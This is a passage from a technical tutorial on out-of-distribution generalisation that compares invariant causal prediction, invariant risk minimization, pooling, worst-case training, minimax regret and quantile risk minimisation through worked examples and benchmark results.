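The second data set describes 4,739 American pupils, and the outcome is whether they later earned a bachelor's degree. It has no experiments that could define the environments or check the result. Peters and colleagues instead created two environments by separating pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college from the rest. Such a split is valid if the splitting variable isn't an effect of the outcome, and distance from a college comes before the degree. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors. For each coefficient, the learner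 combines the confidence intervals from all the accepted sets. At 90% confidence, only two of these combined intervals excluded zero. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

When data arrive in sequence, the learner may not need to define environments. Pfister and colleagues test whether the relation between Y and a set of variables stays fixed over time while those variables change, and apply the method to monetary policy.

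### Empty and incomplete answers

An empty intersection of low-error sets means that no hypothesis passed in every environment. ICP's output is usually empty because too many sets of variables passed, which happens when the environments are too similar or the samples are too small. It can also be empty because no set passed. Li and Goeman would instead output every variable in that case, since no accepted set excludes any of them. The guarantee holds under both conventions. The p-values are more informative than the output alone, because a high p-value for some set suggests a lack of evidence, while low p-values for all sets suggest a broken assumption.

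ICP is especially likely to return few or no variables when causes are highly correlated with other variables. Suppose rain and fertilizer rise and fall together, and the test accepts {rain}, {fertilizer} and {rain, fertilizer}. The intersection of these sets is empty, so ICP returns no variables. But every accepted set contains rain or fertilizer, so if S* is among the accepted sets, at least one of the two variables must be a cause.

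Li and Goeman turn this into a general bound. For any group R of variables, the learner counts how many members of R each accepted set contains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of causes in R is at least the smallest of these counts. The bound holds for all groups at once, so a researcher can choose R after seeing the data. In one simulated data set with ten variables, eight of them causes, ICP at δ = 0.2 found only variable 4. The bound showed with 80% confidence that at least three of variables 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes, and exactly three of them were.

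A second option, also from Li and Goeman, is to tolerate some false causes but keep their expected share of the output below a chosen level. On the same data, with the level set at 20%, their procedure allowed a list of seven variables, five of them true causes. The false share was 2/7, or 29%, which doesn't violate the guarantee because the guarantee covers only the average over repeated data sets.

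### Searching through the subsets

Ten variables have 1,024 subsets to test, and 30 have about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest testing the empty set first, because the output must be empty if the empty set passes. The learner can also consider only small subsets, or first use ordinary regression to select variables that help predict Y. If this selection misses a cause with probability at most δ, the overall failure probability is at most 2δ.

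*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) presents a method that avoids testing every subset of variables. The method scores how much a set's regression coefficients and average squared error differ between environments. For each variable, it searches for the lowest score among the sets that exclude that variable. If even the lowest score is too high to be due to chance, every invariant set must include the variable, so it must be a cause. The search uses branch and bound, an optimisation method that discards whole groups of subsets at a time and gives a guaranteed limit on how far its answer is from the best one. In the paper's experiments, this test found more causes than ICP, but its error control holds only approximately, for large samples.

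*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin et al., 2023) achieves polynomial running time by restricting how the causes act. Its classifiers are conjunctions, which output yes only if every rule in a list holds, such as "mutation A is present and mutation B is absent". One can check the rules in order and stop at the first that fails. Five rules then sort the examples into six groups, one for each possible first failure and one for examples that pass every rule, instead of the 32 that all combinations would produce.

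Their theorem states that if the outcome is independent of the environment within each of these groups, the rules use all of the outcome's direct causes and none of its effects. The algorithm builds the list one rule at a time.

1. It considers the examples that each candidate rule would newly classify as negative, and discards the candidate if their outcomes depend on the environment.
2. It adds the candidate that best separates the negative examples from the positive ones.
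3. It stops when the outcomes of the examples that pass every rule no longer depend on the environment.

The list may still include irrelevant variables, which a later pruning step can remove. The theorem also assumes that the environment directly influences every variable except Y. Because the theorem describes the true distributions, it doesn't bound the probability of selecting a false cause from a finite sample, as ICP does.

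### Hidden variables and changes to the outcome

A hidden variable that influences both Y and one of its causes can make S* fail the test. ICP may then return an indirect cause, but under suitable conditions it still excludes variables that don't influence Y. To prove this, Peters and colleagues take any invariant set and remove the variables that don't influence Y, starting with one that influences no other member of the set. Each smaller set is still invariant, so the intersection can contain only direct or indirect causes. The proof assumes that the data contain no exact cancellations like the one between rain and fertilizer. Pfister and colleagues argue that an indirect cause can count as a true finding, so hidden variables mainly reduce ICP's power.

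One can also weaken the null hypothesis to let the noise depend on the variables in S, as long as its distribution is the same in every environment. Ordinary regression then no longer finds the right coefficients, and Peters and colleagues note that a brute-force search for them takes time exponential in the number of variables.

If some environment changes Y directly, such as through a crop disease, every set will tend to fail the test. If we assume there are at most V such environments, we can accept a set that passes in some group of N − V environments. S* can then still pass, but the test also becomes easier for other sets to pass.

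### Choosing the next experiment

When only rain varies between the regions, ICP finds rain but not fertilizer. An experiment that changes fertilizer would complete the answer, but the learner doesn't know whether to try fertilizer or income. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, use the accepted sets to narrow the choice. They show that, barring coincidences and testing errors, three facts hold:

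- if an experiment changes a direct cause, every accepted set contains it;
- the empty set passes only if no experiment has changed a direct or indirect cause of Y;
- each direct or indirect cause belongs to at least half of the accepted sets.

The first fact makes direct causes the best targets for experiments. The second lets the learner permanently discard a variable if changing it leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The third lets it skip, for the current round, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets. The learner can also restrict itself to variables that improve the prediction of Y when all the others are known, since these include the direct causes. It then picks at random from the remaining variables.

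In the farm example, fertilizer and income each appear in two of the four accepted sets, so the third fact excludes neither. If the learner tries income first, yield stays the same, so the learner discards income and only fertilizer is left.

A set that isn't invariant in the current environments can't become invariant when more arrive, so each round retests only the sets that passed before. To keep the overall failure probability at δ over T rounds, each round uses level δ/T. In simulations by Gamella and Heinze-Deml, these strategies for choosing experiments outperformed random choice across a wide range of settings.

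### Invariant risk minimization

ICP selects from a list of measured variables, but an image's pixels aren't useful variables for this purpose. The same pixel can show the animal in one photograph and the scenery in another, so no fixed set of pixels causes the label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns its own features instead. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, credit IRM with making it possible to search for invariance in practically any kind of data.

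IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. For a given Φ, let W_e(Φ) be the set of final classifiers with the lowest risk in environment e. IRM chooses the pair (Φ, w) with the lowest total risk over the environments, subject to w belonging to all of the sets W_1(Φ), …, W_N(Φ).

This is again an intersection over environments, and the final classifier must be optimal in each one. If Φ outputs both the shape rule's answer and the background rule's, the best final classifier follows background in A and shape in E, so the sets of optimal classifiers don't intersect. Following shape is optimal in every source if Φ outputs only the shape rule's answer. Leaving out a feature can therefore produce a shared optimum where the full class of predictors has none.

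Which features IRM selects depends on the loss. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the two labels are equally common, and Φ outputs only the label indicated by the background. Predicting that label is then the best use of Φ in all five sources, even in E, where it is right 70% of the time. Background has a lower average error than shape, so IRM would select the shortcut. With squared loss, the best final classifier must also output the right degree of confidence, which differs between A and E, so background alone no longer meets the requirement that one classifier be best in every source.

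### The gradient penalty and its failures

Checking whether w is optimal in every environment requires a separate minimisation for each one, repeated for every Φ. The usual implementation instead treats the whole predictor f as Φ, fixes w at multiplication by 1, and checks whether a slightly different multiplier would reduce the risk. It minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(wf) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

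If f has the right scale in an environment, the derivative there is zero. The constant λ determines how heavily the penalty counts.

In the photograph example, let the labels be +1 and −1 and let the loss be squared error. Multiplying the prediction from shape by 0.8 gives a risk of 0.36 and no penalty in any source. For the prediction from background, the best multiplier on average is 0.848. This gives a lower average risk of 0.28, but it incurs a penalty in every source because the multiplier is too small for A to D and too large for E. When λ exceeds about 0.6, shape has the lower total of risk and weighted penalty.

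But the learner can also mix the two features. Suppose f = a · shape + b · background, and the two rules make their errors independently given the label. Let m be the average product of the label and background's answer, which is 0.96 in A to D and 0.40 in E. The derivative is zero in an environment when

0.8a + bm = a² + b² + 1.6abm.

With a = 0.625 and b = 0.331, the two sides are equal for every value of m, apart from rounding. The mixture therefore uses the background, yet its penalty is zero. Its average risk is 0.22, so the method ranks it above shape for any λ, and adding sources that differ only in the reliability of the background would not change this. In a target where background is right only 5% of the time, the mixture's risk is 0.80, while shape's is still 0.36. The mixture would still assign each photograph the same label as shape, so in this example using the background harms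 its confidence but not its error rate.

The number of environments also matters. In a linear model with d features and a single number as the output, each environment adds one equation of this kind. If there are fewer environments than features, the invariant predictor is generally one of a continuous family of solutions, and others in the family usually have a lower risk on the sources. With 100 features and five sources, this family has 95 dimensions. A learner would need many more sources to rule out the other solutions, and even a large number may not be enough if they all vary in the same way, as in the photograph example.

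### When an invariant predictor is the right goal

Even a truly invariant predictor isn't always the best one for new environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that it has the lowest worst-case risk if every possible environment has a modified version in which the invariant features behave as before but the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified environment could be a studio with the same light and wind but a blank background.

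In the studio, no predictor can do better than one that makes the best use of the invariant features. That predictor has the same risk in the studio as in the original environment. Any other predictor therefore has at least as high a risk in some possible environment, so the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk.

The condition fails if every possible environment is an animal's natural habitat, because a predictor that ignores the scenery then always discards useful information. In complete darkness, the animal's appearance no longer has its usual relation to the label, so the features aren't invariant.

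When Koyama and Yamaguchi first circulated their paper, theory supported IRM's worst-case performance only for linear models. Zhang and colleagues, citing a 2021 analysis by Kamath and colleagues among others, later wrote that IRM doesn't generally recover the direct causes even in linear settings, and that its results can depend on the starting point and tuning of the optimisation.

Newer methods for linear models have stronger guarantees. EILLS (2024) adds an invariance penalty to ordinary regression and selects variables explicitly, but its exact version has to try every subset of variables. Zhang and colleagues use their own invariance score as such a penalty and avoid trying every subset. Like IRM, these estimators need environments that differ enough. If the environments are too similar, the estimators may select variables that aren't causes, whereas ICP tends to return a smaller or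 empty set.

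## Choosing between intersection, pooling and worst-case training

Invariance methods search for a relation that stays the same in every environment. Most other alternatives to intersection, like intersection itself, use only a hypothesis's risk in each source. They differ in how they combine the N risks into one score. Pooling minimises the average risk, worst-case training minimises the largest risk, and minimax regret minimises the largest excess risk. Quantile risk minimisation excludes a chosen share of the environments, those with the highest risk, and minimises the largest risk among the rest. The table applies these criteria to the photograph example, with equal sample sizes.

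| Method | Score | Shape | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | average error | 10% | 7.6% | background |
| Worst-case training | largest error | 10% | 30% | shape |
| Minimax regret | largest excess risk | 8 points | 20 points | shape |
| Quantile, worst fifth set aside | largest error in the other four sources | 10% | 2% | background |
| Intersection of threshold sets, b = 22% | pass or fail in each source | pass | fail | shape and any other survivors |

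Only intersection returns a set. The other methods return one answer, even when several hypotheses do almost equally well.

### How worst-case training finds a survivor

Worst-case training over a fixed list of sources is also called group distributionally robust optimization or multi-distribution learning. It is closely tied to intersection, because a hypothesis has an error of at most b in every source exactly when its largest error is at most b. The intersection of the true threshold sets at level b is therefore nonempty exactly when

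min over h of max over i of R_i(h) ≤ b,

provided that some hypothesis in the class attains the minimum. That hypothesis belongs to every nonempty intersection. If the learner lowers b gradually from 100%, background drops out below 30%, texture below 15%, and shape only below 10%.

Worst-case training also works without a cut-off. Let ĥ be the hypothesis in H whose largest measured error is lowest. If all measured errors are within r of the true ones and h* has an error of at most a in every source, then

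max R_i(ĥ) ≤ max R̂_i(ĥ) + r ≤ max R̂_i(h*) + r ≤ a + 2r.

So ĥ is in the benchmark set whenever 2r is at most b − a, the same condition that the midpoint rule requires. Worst-case training within the class uses the same data and gives the same guarantee for an unseen target.

The guarantee is stronger if the target is a mixture of the sources, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the source risks and can't exceed the largest of them. A learner should pool the sources in the target's proportions if it knows them, and worst-case training is suitable if it doesn't.

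But worst-case training returns only one rule, so it doesn't show which others the data allow. It returns shape, although texture's 15% error would also pass. If most animals in a new source are curled up asleep, so that shape fails and texture still works, the learner has no second rule whose disagreement could reveal the failure.

### When one source is much noisier than the others

A rule's largest error can come from badly labeled data rather than from a failure of the rule. Suppose a sixth source has photographs like those from A, with yes-or-no labels, but an annotator has flipped 40% of the labels at random. Background's error there is 40.4% and shape's is 42%. Both rules now have their largest error in this source, so worst-case training chooses background for its 1.6-point advantage there, even though background's error in E is 30%, 20 points higher than shape's.

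Minimax regret avoids this by using excess risk. Shape's excess risk in the noisy source is 1.6 points, so its largest excess risk remains 8 points, compared with 20 for background. With a 22% threshold, the noisy source's set would be empty, so the learner would at least detect a problem.

Minimax regret is related to near-optimal sets as worst-case training is to threshold sets. It minimizes the largest excess risk across sources, and some hypothesis has an excess risk of at most s in every source exactly when that minimum is at most s. In the photograph example, the minimum is 8 points unless one of the other 998 candidates does better, which is why widening the margin by 8 points was enough to keep shape. Excess risk is harder to measure than error because the learner also has to estimate the lowest risk in each source. Its measured excess risks may therefore be off by 2r instead of r.

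### Setting aside the worst environments

Worst-case training may also be too cautious if the worst environment is very rare. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that source and target environments are drawn at random from the same distribution. For a chosen level p, they look for the hypothesis with the lowest upper bound on risk that holds in at least a share p of environments. This is worst-case training when p = 1, while p = 0.5 minimises the median risk, which is the same as minimising the average risk if the median and average are equal for every hypothesis.

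When applied to the N sources, the criterion matches the relaxed benchmark set, whose members may have risk above b in a share γ of the sources. The set is nonempty exactly when the lowest achievable risk at level p = 1 − γ is at most b. The criterion shares this set's weakness, since at p = 0.8 the learner ignores E and chooses background.

The algorithm that Eastwood and colleagues use in practice behaves differently because it first fits a smooth curve to the measured risks. The curve extends beyond the largest measured risk, so a hypothesis with widely spread risks scores badly at high levels. If the curve is a normal distribution, the score is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Background's five errors have a mean of 7.6% and a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so its score at p = 0.8 is about 18%, compared with 10% for shape. Shape has the better score at every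 level above about p = 0.58.

As p approaches 1, the spread dominates the score. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm approaches the lowest-risk hypothesis among those whose risk is the same in every environment. It is therefore related to the invariance methods, and Eastwood and colleagues prove that it recovers the causal coefficients in some linear models. The smoothing matters most when there are few sources, because five risks give almost no information about how often a sixth would be higher than all of them.

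### Why N + d examples can be enough

Certifying a member of the benchmark set takes on the order of N·d examples in the worst case. Multi-distribution learning needs only about N + d, although it too demands a low error in every source. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that

(d + N)/ε²

examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the largest expected error within ε of the lowest that any single hypothesis in H achieves. This matches the best known lower bound. With d = 1,000, N = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 440,000 examples, whereas d·N/ε² gives 40 million. By the same reckoning, which ignores constants and logarithms, two earlier methods would need about 2.4 million and 160 million.

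The method works like a game between a learner and an adversary.

1. The adversary puts a weight on each source.
2. The learner finds a hypothesis with a low error on the weighted mixture.
3. The adversary raises the weights of the sources where that hypothesis does badly, and the game returns to step 2.
4. After many rounds, the learner keeps all the hypotheses it has found. For each new input, it picks one of them at random to make the prediction.

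In the photograph example, the learner chooses background when the weights are equal. Background's 30% error in E then raises E's weight, and once that weight exceeds two sevenths, the learner switches to shape. Shape has the same error rate in every environment, so the weights stop changing.

Fitting a hypothesis to a mixture of N sources takes about d/ε² examples, regardless of N. Testing one finished hypothesis takes about 1/ε² examples per source, however rich the class is, so the two steps together take about (d + N)/ε². The total stays that low only if the rounds can share examples and the learner can decide where to draw each new example after seeing the earlier ones. The learner can't know in advance which sources will be difficult, and a fixed allowance for every source would waste examples on the easy ones.

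*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gave nearly the same bound as Zhang and colleagues at about the same time. Its algorithm can take exponential time, while theirs only needs a routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a given sample.

The small number of examples depends on letting the learner choose at random among hypotheses, which can give a lower worst-case error than any single hypothesis. Suppose one rule errs on 4% of the photographs in one source and 24% in another, and a second rule does the reverse. Each has a worst-case error of 24%, but tossing a coin between them for each photograph gives an expected error of 14% in both sources. Zhang and colleagues show that if the learner must return a single fixed member of H, some problems require on the order of d·N/ε² examples, so the product of d and N can appear even without an unseen target.

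The 1,001 classifiers from the N·d lower bound show why such a combination isn't a substitute for a survivor. One special classifier errs on 10% of photographs in every source, and each of the other 1,000 errs on 28% in one source and 10% in the rest. Choosing one of the 1,001 at random for each photograph uses no data, yet its expected error is 13.6% in each source, well below the 22% limit. In the target, the special classifier is always right and the others are right half the time, so the same random choice errs on almost 50%.

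Source error is even more misleading for a majority vote. The classifiers err independently in the sources, so more than half of them are almost never wrong on the same input. The vote's error is therefore close to zero in every source, but it is about 49% in the target. The benchmark set contains only the special classifier, so neither combination satisfies the guarantee relative to that set.

Combining hypotheses is appropriate when the predictor can tell which group an input belongs to. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, study groups that may overlap, such as patients over 60 and patients with diabetes. Their learner predicts nearly as well in each group as the best hypothesis for that group. The best hypothesis usually differs between groups, so the learned predictor generally lies outside the hypothesis class.

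With 1,000 hypotheses, five groups and 2,000 examples per group, the general rate is about 6.5 percentage points of excess risk, ignoring constants. It falls to about 0.4 points if the labels satisfy a noise condition, which the learner doesn't have to know. But this doesn't solve the problem of an unseen environment, because a photograph from a new source belongs to none of the existing groups.

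### When the cheaper rate returns

Dwork and colleagues identify one case in which a combination is also a survivor. They call a class majority-closed if the majority vote of any finite list of its members, repetitions allowed, is also in the class. The frost rules have this property because the majority vote of rules of the form "frost below t" is another rule of that form, with a threshold near the median. Linear classifiers generally don't, because the majority vote of three linear classifiers in a plane can have a bent boundary.

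If the class is majority-closed and b is more than 2a, then on the order of

(d + N + ln(1/δ))/(b − 2a)²

examples are enough to find a member of the benchmark set, up to logarithmic factors. The learner first uses the game to find a list of hypotheses whose average error in every source is at most a + (b − 2a)/2. The vote's error is at most twice this average, which is b. The same vote also belongs to every relaxed benchmark set, because it exceeds b in no source.

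Closure helps partly by making the goal easier. If the class of 1,001 classifiers also contained their majority vote, the vote would be in the benchmark set. The worst target error in that set would then be at least 49%, the vote's own error, so the learner could return the vote without breaking the guarantee.

Even with closure, the new formula doesn't always give a smaller sample size. With a = 10% and b = 22%, the gap b − 2a is only 2 percentage points. For d = 1,000 and N = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 2.8 million examples, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary threshold sets. If a is 5%, the formula gives about 76,000, a tenth of the 760,000 for ordinary threshold sets.

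### Rare situations in grid worlds

Averaging can hide a shortcut that fails only in rare situations, as an experiment in reinforcement learning shows. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to steer a mouse through small mazes. The reward is for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. A policy that just goes to the corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is later placed elsewhere, the corner-seeking policy still navigates competently to the empty corner, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

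Their first theorem explains the risk. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in at most 1% of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best average, so training that can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best can stop at this policy. With minimax regret, a policy within 0.01 of the best possible score falls at most 0.01 short of the optimum in every maze, and so in every mixture of mazes.

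This second result assumes that the policy sees the whole maze, which means that some policy is optimal in every maze. The photograph classifier doesn't see which source a photograph comes from, so its largest excess risk across sources can be reduced to 8 points at best, instead of zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three games on 13 × 13 grids: the corner game, a game where cheese usually lay on a dish, and a game with keys for opening chests. They varied the share of revealing mazes, in which the two goals conflict, from 0.001% to 10%, and trained each configuration with three to eight random seeds. Agents trained on average reward learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until the share reached about 10%, and in the dish game until it reached about 1%.

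The regret-based methods store the mazes in which the policy seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward, and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of mazes were revealing. The most capable version, which also edited stored mazes and computed the best possible reward exactly, was robust in all three games at every share of revealing mazes tested above zero.

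In the chest game, the editing method did worse than average-reward training when it had to estimate the best possible reward, and so the regret, from past attempts. High rewards in the revealing mazes were hard to reach by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible reward there and trained on the wrong mazes. Training on the lowest reward instead of the largest regret can also teach the wrong goal if some mazes allow only a low reward, much as the noisy sixth source skewed worst-case training.

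The theorems also assume that training can reach the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour there. A simulator can generate a maze with the cheese moved, but a learner with data from five hospitals can't generate a sixth that behaves differently. Raising the weight of E helps only if E is among the sources.

### Pooling on standard benchmarks

Pooling does better on benchmarks of real images than the photograph example suggests. Eastwood and colleagues report results on five image collections from the DomainBed benchmark, each with four or six environments. They trained on all but one environment, measured accuracy on the one left out, and averaged over the choices of which to leave out.

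| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worst-case training | 60.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.6% |
| Pooling | 63.3% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 64.1% |
| CORAL, which aligns features across environments | 64.6% |

Much of worst-case training's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it reached 33.3% accuracy, against 40.9% for pooling. On the other four collections, it averaged 67.6%, against 68.9% for pooling.

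Dwork and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues that found carefully tuned pooling can be highly competitive with specialised methods on standard benchmarks. They also cite theoretical work identifying settings where invariance and other general-purpose methods can't fundamentally improve on pooling. A learner should therefore have a reason to expect a damaging shortcut before giving up pooling's efficiency.

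But pooling should do best on average error across environments. As Dwork, Hu and Shao point out, an average error of 25% could come from a hypothesis that is perfect in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the rest. A benchmark with only four or six environments gives little evidence about such failures.

Eastwood and colleagues therefore also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the loss on the test cameras, where lower is better.

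| Training | Average | Exceeded by a tenth of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Worst-case | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, p = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Worst-case training did worse than pooling even on the worst camera, since the camera with the largest training loss may not resemble the hardest test camera. Quantile training also did worse than pooling on average, though it is not designed to maximize the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample.

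The expected trade-off is clearer in a collection of molecules with 43,793 test environments. Pooling had the lowest average loss, at 0.051, but its largest loss was 16.0. Quantile training at p = 0.99 had an average loss of 0.053 and a largest loss of 7.2.

ColoredMNIST is an artificial benchmark with a shortcut that neither worst-case training nor threshold sets can remove. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. The shortcut is the digit's colour, which gives the right label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Pooling reached a test accuracy of 27.9% and worst-case training 29.0%.

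Worst-case training fails here because colour's largest training error is 20%, lower than shape's 25%, so any threshold that keeps shape also keeps colour. Quantile training reached 71.4% accuracy, close to the 72.1% that pooling achieved on grey digits, because it penalised the difference between colour's two errors. It reached only 53.4% without a warm-up phase of pooling.

An intersection that kept both the shape and colour rules would at least give a warning through their disagreement, without test labels. If the rules err independently given the label, they disagree on 30% to 35% of the training digits and 70% of the test digits. These experiments didn't include an intersection method, so they don't show how often such a warning would be useful on real data.

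### Matching the method to the situation

The choice depends on how the target relates to the sources and on whether one answer is enough.

| Situation | Method to prefer | Reason | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target mixes the sources in known proportions | Pooling, weighted in those proportions | It minimises the error that matters | The target's proportions turn out to be different |
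| One rule is optimal everywhere, and each source gives only weak evidence | Pooling | It adds the evidence together | The sources' near-optimal sets separate as samples grow |
| The target mixes the sources in unknown proportions | Worst-case training | It limits the error on every mixture | One noisy source determines the result |
| Some sources have much noisier labels than others | Minimax regret | It compares each error with the best achievable there | The ranking changes when fresh data revise the best achievable errors |
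| There are many randomly drawn sources, and rare failures are tolerable | Quantile risk minimisation | It limits the risk in most environments | The failures are concentrated in environments like the target |
| The target may differ from every source, and a rule that is good enough in all of them probably exists | Intersection of threshold sets | It shows which rules the data still allow | The intersection is empty, or the survivors disagree widely on unlabelled target data |
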